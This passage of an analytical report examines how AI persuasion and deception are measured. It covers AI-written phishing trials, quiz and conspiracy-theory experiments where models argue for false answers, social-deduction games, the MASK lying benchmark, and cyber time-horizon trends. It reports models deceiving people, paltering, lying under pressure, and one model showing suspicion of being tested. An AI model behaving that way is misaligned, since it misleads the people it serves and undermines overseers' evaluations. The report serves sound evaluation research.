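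If human-written and AI-written emails go to similar people in the same weeks, comparing them removes the effect of recipients becoming more careful. It doesn't remove the effect of changes in how the emails were made, and those changes were large. In the 2023 round, the human specialists and ChatGPT each had one afternoon to work from the same prompt. They produced four pairs of plain-text emails, which Hoxhunt sent to 53,127 people. By November 2024, an AI agent was writing emails to suit each recipient's role and country. Hoxhunt doesn't say how much time the red team had in the later rounds, or how many different emails it wrote.

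With only four emails on each side, one unusually good idea among the human emails could also account for much of the red team's lead in 2023. Failure rates depend heavily on the type of message. *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)*, Hoxhunt's annual review (Baker and Cartier, 2026), reports that simulated calendar invitations fooled up to 24 percent of users, several times the usual rate.

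The later AI results also include human work, because the agent both invented new phishing emails and improved ones that people had written. Hoxhunt does not report the two tasks separately, so the 2.78 percent may partly reflect the skill of the human writers the AI was being compared with. A company deciding whether to replace its human writers would want the results for the newly invented emails alone.

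Even the relative figure can change with who receives the emails. In November 2024, AI was better than the red team at fooling new users but worse at fooling experienced ones. If a later round had included more new users, AI would have gained on the red team even if its emails hadn't improved. Hoxhunt reports that by March 2025 AI did at least as well as the red team at every skill level, so a change in the mix of users is a less likely explanation for AI overtaking the red team, though it could still have affected the size of the lead.

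Unlike Hoxhunt, Osterman Research considers the absolute rates worth attention in their own right, including the human rate's fall by nearly half. It notes that everyone in the data had used Hoxhunt's training and says a comparison with people trained in other ways would have been even more interesting.

Without such a group, nobody can tell whether training caused the fall. Training is a plausible cause, since Hoxhunt's 2023 round found failure rates above 14 percent among the least trained users and between 2 and 4 percent among experienced ones. But people who stay in a training programme may be more careful to begin with. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found training ineffective in a study of 12,511 people at a US financial technology company. The study did not test Hoxhunt's programme, but its result is a good reason not to assume that training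 explains the fall. The red team's later emails may instead have been less tempting.

Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in claiming both that AI phishing is now better than human phishing and that training protects people against it. The article announcing the results also advertises the company's AI phishing agent as a training product. The failure rates may still be right, and a company trying only to alarm its customers would be unlikely to publish a falling AI rate. But Hoxhunt gives no confidence intervals and too little detail for an outsider to check the comparison.

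Osterman Research said in 2025 that the next round would be the most interesting because it would show whether the AI rate kept rising. Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, a product page updated in July 2026, says the company's agents beat elite red teams in its 2026 testing and cites the annual review. Neither the page nor the web edition of the review gives failure rates. Baker and Cartier instead report how much of the phishing that reaches users shows signs of AI, which measures how often attackers use AI, not how well it works. The published series therefore ends in March 2025, with a single rise between two rounds.

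### Larger and newer trials

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) avoided several of these problems by testing different kinds of email in one experiment. The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Some got a general email written by a person or a model. Others got an email that a model had tailored using public information about them, and a small group got one that a person had tailored.

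General emails had a click rate of 3.9 percent, AI-tailored emails 10.0 percent and human-tailored emails 24.2 percent. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, 100 people received the human-tailored emails, which gives a confidence interval of about 16 to 33 percent for that click rate. The human lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the group was small.

This result casts doubt on the tie that Heiding and colleagues found in 2024. The experts in that study wrote one email for everybody, whereas here people tailored each message and did more than twice as well as AI. This doesn't show that the best AI systems are still behind, because Czybik and colleagues used open models on their own computers and didn't try to find the best prompts. They describe their AI result as a conservative lower bound, and it is weak evidence of how well the strongest models available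 in 2026 would perform.

The experiment also helps interpret the change from 2023 to 2024 in the earlier series. Tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 2.6, with the same generation of models and similar recipients. Heiding and colleagues switched from a general AI email to individually tailored ones between their two studies, and their AI click rate rose by a factor of 1.8. The effect of tailoring won't be identical in both settings, and a rate that starts at 30 percent has less room to multiply. Still, tailoring could plausibly account for the whole increase without a better model.

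The evidence that AI matches people at writing general emails is much stronger than a tie between groups of 24 and 26. Phishing Tackle gives the click rates in the university experiment as 4.1 percent for human emails and 3.7 percent for AI ones. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) had already compared the two among about 9,000 employees of another university, and Czybik and colleagues summarise it as finding that AI matched the human emails. AI therefore seems to have reached parity at this simpler task by 2024. A test of general emails might not reveal much further progress, because most people have little reason to click on a message that has nothing to do with them, even if it is very well written.

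Placing these trials on one timeline would be a mistake. Automated, tailored AI emails scored 54 percent in the 2024 campus trial, 2.78 percent at Hoxhunt in March 2025 and 10.0 percent in the 2026 university study. Differences in the recipients are a more likely explanation than AI phishing almost ceasing to work and then partly recovering. Heiding and colleagues wrote to volunteers who had signed up to receive emails, while Hoxhunt wrote to employees who regularly receive simulated attacks.

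### Ratings instead of clicks

Some of the newest research measures people's stated reactions to phishing emails instead of clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) had 180 US workers read phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote using increasing amounts of information about their jobs. They knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

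Each of the three steps up in personal detail added 2.4 points to the convincingness rating and raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 percent. Over all three steps, the rating rose by about 7 points and the odds roughly doubled. If we assume that 20 percent of people would open the link in the least personal email, about 34 percent would open it in the most personal one.

The people who gave these answers had been told to expect phishing and risked nothing by picking any option. They may have been more suspicious than they would be when busy at work, or less careful because the links were harmless. The ratings are more useful for explaining why an email works than for predicting how many people will click. Francia and colleagues found that personal details helped when they fitted the recipient's job and made people suspicious when they were wrong or vague. Czybik and colleagues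 saw a similar pattern in real clicks, which were most common among people with a low to medium amount of public information.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, also relied on ratings. They found that people were less suspicious of AI messages drawing on social media posts than of real phishing emails. They sent no messages to the people whose posts they used, so their result can't be added to a series of click rates, and a drop in suspicion might lead to many more clicks or hardly any more.

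The publication dates of these papers can also mislead. Francia and colleagues published in September 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected their social media data in mid-2024 and used models available at the time. On a chart arranged by publication date, both would appear as evidence about AI in 2026, although the models they tested were two years older.

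## Measuring deception

A phishing email is deceptive by design because it misrepresents its sender. In most persuasion experiments, it is much less clear whether a model has deceived anyone, because a shift in opinion scores the same whether the model used accurate statistics or invented ones.

Counting a model's lies doesn't separate its ability to lie from its willingness to, and it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the lies. To measure how well a model deceives people, researchers have to know what is true, tell the model to argue against it, and check whether people's beliefs become less accurate.

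### Steering people towards wrong answers

A quiz suits the measurement of deception because its questions have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to influence their answers. Earlier versions list Schoenegger as first author.

The main experiment had 888 quiz takers and 354 human persuaders. The researchers randomly assigned quiz takers to work alone, chat with a human persuader or chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers randomly chose which one the persuader was told to argue for and hid this instruction from the quiz taker. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could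 be a person or an AI and that the partner's input might not help.

A follow-up experiment tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions, with finance and conspiracy theories in place of forecasts.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8 pp) | 62.4% (−7.8 pp) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2 pp) | 55.1% (−15.1 pp) |
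| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3 pp) | 57.8% (−17.5 pp) |

Claude beat the human persuaders by 4.4 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 7.3 points when arguing for wrong ones, with margins of error of roughly 3 and 4 points.

Both models changed accuracy more by deceiving than by helping, but there were also more right answers to change than wrong ones. Of every 100 answers people gave alone, about 70 were right and 30 were wrong. Claude's truthful arguments corrected a net 12 of the 30 wrong answers, or 41 percent, while its deceptive arguments made a net 15 of the 70 right answers wrong, or 22 percent. By this measure, truthful arguments were clearly more effective than deceptive ones, perhaps because people already knew many of the right answers for certain.

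DeepSeek's 17.5 percentage point reduction isn't directly comparable to Claude's 15.1 because the two models faced different questions and participants. The follow-up also had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the main experiment, using only the question types that both experiments included. Participants chose the wrong answer DeepSeek argued for 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.2 percent for human persuaders. When arguing for right answers, DeepSeek had no clear lead. DeepSeek and Claude came out within months of each other, so even a perfect comparison of the two would provide little information about progress.

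The human persuaders were paid to succeed but wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Claude also used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, which statistically accounted for part of its lead. This probably doesn't explain AI's advantage in general, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI won the expert contest while using fewer such words than people did.

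#### Fading over ten questions

The AI persuaders became less effective as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. On the first question, Claude persuaded quiz takers about 13 percentage points more often than people did, but this lead shrank by about 1 point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was gone by the end.

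Most of Claude's decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues think people learned to distrust it. Claude's overall success rate with a quiz taker was 60.5 percent after that person had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer Claude argued against, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. People who hold out may simply be more knowledgeable or more stubborn, but the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

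Quiz length therefore affects the score. On the fitted line, Claude's average lead is 12 pp over three questions and 8.5 pp over ten. A laboratory that shortened its quiz from ten questions to three would report a gain of 3.5 pp without changing the model.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Quiz answers are easy to check, but few people care deeply about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI persuades people toward true and false beliefs on a more serious subject, conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then talked to an AI that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

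An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of these theories as false and 2 percent as true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for something false. The study had no control group because earlier experiments of this type had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. The figures below are changes from before to after the conversation.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
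|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, with or without the safeguards.

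The averages were similar, but people responded differently. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Small shifts were more common when the AI argued for the theory, as if people had decided there might be some truth in it.

Among the three newer models in the table, Claude raised belief the most, even though its rate of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. Three models are too few to establish how lying relates to persuasion, but the false-claim rate is a poor substitute for measuring what people end up believing.

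Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its success at promoting conspiracy theories by more than 60 percent, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute this largely to the model switching sides, as it often did in the 15 percent of conversations where it failed to promote the theory. Judging by their figures, weaker arguments appear to have mattered at least as much. In the conversations where GPT-4o did promote the theory, it kept only 64 percent of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. That drop of about 4.3 points is larger than the further 3-point drop from including the other conversations.

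The effects were also easy to reverse in the short term. Afterward, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief then fell about 6 points below its starting level.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the newer models, the share willing to post in support of their conspiracy theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after AI argued against it. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant. The experiment used mock posts to avoid spreading conspiracy theories online.

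GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that experiment, is missing from the table because it mostly did not follow the instruction. It promoted the conspiracy theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was told to, and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. GPT-5.2's apparent failure to deceive mainly reflects this low compliance rather than a lack of ability.

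### False claims and false beliefs

Researchers can also fact-check the claims a model makes to persuade people. In the Levers experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Asking a model for as many facts as possible may lead it to include claims on topics where it is less reliable.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a related pattern in the expert contest, where the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, compared with 89 percent for all claims. Groups that make many claims also make many accurate ones, so this is only modest evidence that false claims persuade. But if people had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

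Participants did not seem to notice which persuaders were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how deceived people felt. People's sense of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

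Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a yearly figure for "AI accuracy" would depend heavily on which models were averaged.

Fact-checking can show that a chatbot's claim is false, but not whether the chatbot lied or whether anyone was deceived. Suppose a chatbot says that unemployment is 6 percent when it is really 4 percent. It may have made a mistake because it learned an old figure. If it gives the correct figure when asked neutrally and the wrong one only when that helps its argument, the claim looks much more like a lie. And if the listener knows the real figure and ignores the claim, nobody is deceived.

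A model can also deceive without making false claims, by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is called paltering. Costello and colleagues studied conversations in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 11 points in the two experiments without the accuracy instruction, and by about 5 points in the one with it. A company could therefore reduce its model's false claims every year without making the model much less misleading.

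### Games between models

Using models as targets avoids the ethical problem of deceiving people. Many such tests are social-deduction games, in which some players have a secret role. In Among Us, a few impostors try to eliminate the other players, called crewmates, without getting caught. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by identifying the impostors and voting them out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso introduced a version for language models in 2025. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes it as ranking models on both deceiving and detecting deception.

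The ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess that turns the gap between two ratings into an expected result. If model A has a rating of 1,600 and model B has 1,500, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((1,500 − 1,600) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64.

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser. If at most 32 points can change hands, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, if it wins as expected, and loses about 20 if B wins. Over many games, the ratings settle at values where the expected results match the actual ones.

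Ratings only measure models relative to each other, so a model's score depends on its opponents. Suppose model A is rated 1,600, and next year the organisers replace its opponents with models that are 100 points stronger and again set the pool's average to 1,500. Model A would then win half its games and drop to 1,500, even though it hadn't changed. Conversely, if every model gets better at lying and at catching liars, the average rating will still be 1,500. Keeping some old models in the pool as anchors would solve much of this problem.

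An impostor in Among Us can also win because it moved cleverly, its fellow impostor played well or the crewmates were careless. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of 1,100 games between models, found that impostors mostly avoided clear statements rather than lying outright, and that deception rarely improved their chances of winning. A model's rating could therefore rise just because it plans better.

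Text-only versions of the game also leave out what players can see. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), eight models play in a virtual world and receive images from their character's point of view, so an impostor can give itself away by where it walks as easily as by what it writes. A ranking from text-only play may not hold in that setting, and is even less likely to hold with people.

Some evidence suggests that games between models poorly predict influence over people. In MakeMeSay, a game designed by OpenAI, one model tries to trick another into saying a secret codeword. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 won 13 percent of its games against a small Grok model and Grok 4.1 won none. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8 percent. xAI concluded from these results that its models posed little risk from advanced persuasion.

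Yet Grok 4 raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 21 points. Getting someone to say a particular word is a different skill from winning an argument, and a suspicious model may be harder to trick than a curious person. In the quiz study, however, people grew warier of the AI as they went along, which a model cannot do if it starts each game afresh. Success against models could therefore overstate or understate success against people.

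### Lying under pressure

MASK, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures more narrowly whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intention that someone else accept it as true. This definition separates honesty, which is whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy, which is whether its beliefs match the facts.

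MASK compares a model's answers in two situations. Testers might ask a model neutrally, several times, whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. If it consistently answers yes, MASK treats that as its belief. In a separate conversation, the testers give the model a task that rewards the opposite answer, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that wants poverty to look low. If the model writes that the rate was below 5 percent, it has lied. If it avoids answering, MASK counts the reply as evasive.

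A model that had always believed the rate was below 5 percent would be wrong but honest. Tests that only check facts don't distinguish error from dishonesty, so models can appear to become more honest by learning more.

Ren and colleagues found that most models lied often. Among the ten models they highlighted, the rate of lying ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. An AI judge classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 86 percent of the time, so differences of a few points between models are not very reliable.

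MASK measures a model's propensity to lie rather than its skill at deceiving, since it doesn't test the lies on people and counts a clumsy lie the same as a convincing one. Its results also partly reflect obedience, because between 15 and 25 percent of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those on disinformation, directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't believe. The test misses almost all paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark* says that the test records lies of omission as evasion.

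The usual honesty score is the percentage of replies that are not lies, so evasive replies count the same as honest ones. Suppose a model gives 50 honest, 40 dishonest and 10 evasive replies out of 100, and its successor gives 40 honest, 20 dishonest and 40 evasive replies. The score rises from 60 to 80, although the successor gives fewer honest replies. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, another forum post, criticises the score for this reason.

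#### Do more capable models lie more?

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Other versions of their honesty measure gave weaker correlations, and in their forum post they were confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

*Smarter Models Lie Less* compared MASK scores with three tests of general ability instead of compute and found the opposite tendency, with more capable models scoring as more honest. Honesty had correlations of 0.52 and 0.47 with two of the tests, and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, which could easily be chance. The results may disagree partly because the studies tested different sets of models, and partly because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do once its developer has finished training it.

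A small 2026 project, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, supports the idea that developers' choices matter more than model size. It tested seven recent models. Most were at least as dishonest as the old pattern would predict, but two were much more honest and also among the most accurate, so high capability does not force models to lie.

### Several generations under fixed rules

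One public series, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, tests several generations of models on the same 500 private questions, which developers cannot train on. The table compares older and newer models from five companies. A higher score means fewer lies, and the margins of error combine the published ones.

| Older → newer model | Honesty score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4, both with extended reasoning | 82.1 → 95.3 | +13.2 (±2.6) |
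| Gemini 2.0 Pro → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7 → 55.9 | +7.3 (±4.2) |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.5 | 60.1 → 56.9 | −3.1 (±4.5) |
| DeepSeek R1, January → May 2025 | 57.3 → 53.0 | −4.3 (±4.9) |
| Llama 3.1 405B → Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4 → 49.7 | −11.7 (±2.6) |

The newer models from Anthropic and Google lied less than their predecessors, while Meta's lied more. The changes for OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models were within the margin of error.

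Even Anthropic's models did not improve steadily. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored 79.0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored about 72 without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning therefore scored 23 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it, but only 13 points higher when both models used it.

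All the models in the table were on Scale AI's *MASK* page by September 2025, so these comparisons do not include the strongest models of 2026.

xAI's own results are more recent but less consistent. It reported a lying rate of 43 percent for Grok 4, 46 to 49 percent for Grok 4.1 and 27 percent for Grok 4.20. The Grok 4.1 card says that honesty training made the model lie less, although both versions of the model lied more than Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version of MASK, yet listed the same 43 percent for Grok 4 as before. If it carried that figure over from the original test, some of the improvement may come from the modification. xAI itself suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest because it follows instructions better.

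The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, change the series again by reporting results on a test called MASK-Rectified. These scores cannot continue the earlier series unless the company reruns an older model on the new test. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Grok 4.20's output included explicit suspicion of a test in about 9 percent of xAI's safety audits.

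Multi-year evidence on deception is much more limited than evidence on persuasion. In persuasion research, older and newer models from the same company have argued with people under the same protocol. The leaderboard compares models on lying in a similar way, but it covers little more than a year and includes no people for the models to deceive.

The conspiracy experiments come closest to comparing how well different generations of models deceive people. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, and the three newer models that mostly followed the instruction raised it by 16 to 23. This could be progress in deception, but the newer models came from other companies and were tested on different participants in a slightly different experiment. They also tended to do better than GPT-4o at debunking, which suggests either that they are better at arguing for anything or that the newer experiment produced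 larger shifts in general. Costello and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to mislead people, so its results don't show how well it can deceive them. Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards for their first experiment. Doing the same with GPT-5.2 and testing both models side by side would show whether the newer model is also better at deceiving people when it tries.

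## Estimating a yearly rate from few measurements

Two comparable scores are enough to calculate a yearly rate. If models shifted opinion by 8 percentage points in 2025 and 10 in 2026, they gained 2 points in a year. A forecast needs more than two scores, because two don't show the shape of the trend. The invented figures below continue the same two results in four ways. In the row that levels off, each year's gain is half the previous one.

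| Shape of the trend | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Steady percentage growth | 8 | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Levelling off | 8 | 10 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Single jump | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Three yearly measurements may still be too few to show the shape of the trend. The test is to subtract the first year's gain from the second year's, which gives 0 pp for the straight line, +0.5 pp for percentage growth, −1 pp for levelling off and −2 pp for the jump. This calculation uses the middle score twice, so its margin of error is √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 times that of a single score. If each score has a margin of 1.5 pp, the difference has a margin of 3.7 pp, which is too large to tell the four shapes apart.

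A researcher can estimate the yearly rate more precisely by assuming that the trend is a straight line. With the same 1.5 pp margins and one round a year, the margin on the yearly rate is 2.1 pp after two rounds, 1.1 pp after three and 0.7 pp after four. A real gain of 1 pp a year would probably not be distinguishable from chance until the fourth round.

### How hacking tests produce a doubling time

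Researchers have much better estimates of the rate of progress in autonomous hacking. In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of the longest cyber tasks a model can usually finish was doubling roughly every eight months, which it called an upper bound on the doubling time. Its 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. That length therefore grows 2.8-fold a year at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one.

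Both estimates use a measure called the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR developed for software tasks and explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It works as follows:

1. Testers collect self-contained tasks that a model either completes or fails.
2. They time human experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks.
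3. Each model attempts the tasks under the same limits. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, a token being a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.
4. For each model, the testers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human needs.
5. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.
6. The testers plot the horizons of the leading models by release date on a logarithmic scale and draw a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

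In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write METR's original curve as log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. Suppose α is 3, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes. At 50 percent success the left side is 0, so log₂(t) is 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes. At 80 percent the left side is 1.39, so log₂(t) is about 3.2 and the horizon is about 9 minutes. If the leading model's horizon grew from 10 to 80 minutes in two years, it would have doubled three times, or once every eight months.

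The estimated doubling time depends on the period covered, how much work a model may do on each task, and which tasks are used. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that offensive hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models from the past year was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. METR (2026) found that using a new set of tasks shortened its estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

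Errors in the human times affect the rate less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as the testers thought, every horizon doubles, but the slope of the line stays the same.

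Even these data don't determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results, including one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. The exponential curve, which assumes steady doubling, gives an average forecast of July 2032 for a horizon of 125 years of human work. One of the accelerating curves gives December 2029, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches even a one-month horizon. METR prefers the exponential trend because it has seen no slowdown, and notes that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Two or three persuasion scores are too few to determine the shape of a trend when this much longer series cannot.

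AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Two models released after AISI's February 2026 estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress.

### Why persuasion has no equivalent scale

The time horizon works because tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too, but this relationship is imperfect even for software. Nguyen and Fithian studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

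The relationship can also fail completely. METR (2026) points out that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

Nobody has found a similar scale for persuasion. A skilled canvasser might change one voter's mind about a tax in ten minutes and never change another's, however long they talked. Opinions also change gradually, so the task has no definite endpoint. And testers can't reset a participant who has already heard the argument, as they can reset a hacking task to run it again.

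Researchers could instead rank the difficulty of requests, such as asking for donations of £1, £10 and £100, by how often skilled people succeed with them. But all the requests that every human persuader failed at would tie for hardest. The ranking would also change with the audience, since £100 is a small request to some people and an impossible one to others.

Even without such a scale, the expert contest gives a rough check on whether AI persuasion is improving as fast as AI hacking. AI's effect stayed at about 13 pp between the first and third studies, which were probably about five months apart. It would have risen to about 20 pp if persuasive effects had doubled every eight months, or about 27 pp if they had doubled every 4.7 months.

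The two abilities probably improve at different speeds because hacking provides much clearer feedback. AISI found that extra computing during a task helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. A chatbot can see a person's replies but not whether their opinion has really changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at these tasks than at coding, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

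An opinion scale also limits how many times an effect can double. If participants start at an average of 50 out of 100, an effect of 12 pp can double only twice, to 48 pp, because the average can rise by at most 50. A time horizon of one minute can double ten times and reach 17 hours.

### Converting compute into years

Another way to get a yearly figure is to start from the growth in training compute. In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times the compute went with a gain of 1.59 pp. Suppose that compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 4.5 is 0.653, so a year's growth is about two-thirds of a tenfold increase, and the expected gain is:

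1.59 × 0.653 = 1.04 pp a year

The interval around the slope gives a range of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points a year. The assumed growth rate matters about as much, since threefold yearly growth would give 0.8 points a year and tenfold growth 1.6. The slope for models that companies had post-trained themselves, which are the ones most people use, gives only 0.2 points a year, with a range from −0.8 to 1.2.

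The estimate of 1.04 pp a year reflects only growth in compute and leaves out most of what changes between models, so it is not a forecast of how persuasive next year's models will be. At that rate, it would take more than three years to match the 3.50 pp gain between the two versions of GPT-4o, which were dated less than eight months apart.

Compute may not grow at a steady rate either. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability and that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the conversion, most of the 2026 Claude models would be at least 0.5 pp less persuasive than GPT-4.5, although they are far more capable in general.

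The 1 pp figure is still useful for planning, because an annual test that can't detect a gain of that size can't show whether growth in compute alone is making models more persuasive.

### How many participants a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when there is a real one. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For two click rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is:

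n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. Suppose an older model's phishing emails get 44 percent of people to click, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 54 percent with a newer model. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.246 + 0.248) / 0.01, or about 390 people in each group.

A trial with 26 people per group, about the size of the groups in the 2024 campus trial, would have only an 11 percent chance of detecting this 10 pp rise. The measured difference would have to be at least 27 pp to be statistically significant, so a trial that detected the rise would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.7.

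Trials need far more people when click rates are low. At rates like Hoxhunt's, detecting a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 percent takes about 16,800 people in each group. Measuring a change in AI's lead over human writers between two years also takes more people than comparing two models, because each of the four click rates adds its own uncertainty. With click rates near 50 percent, detecting a change of 10 percentage points in the lead would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in total.

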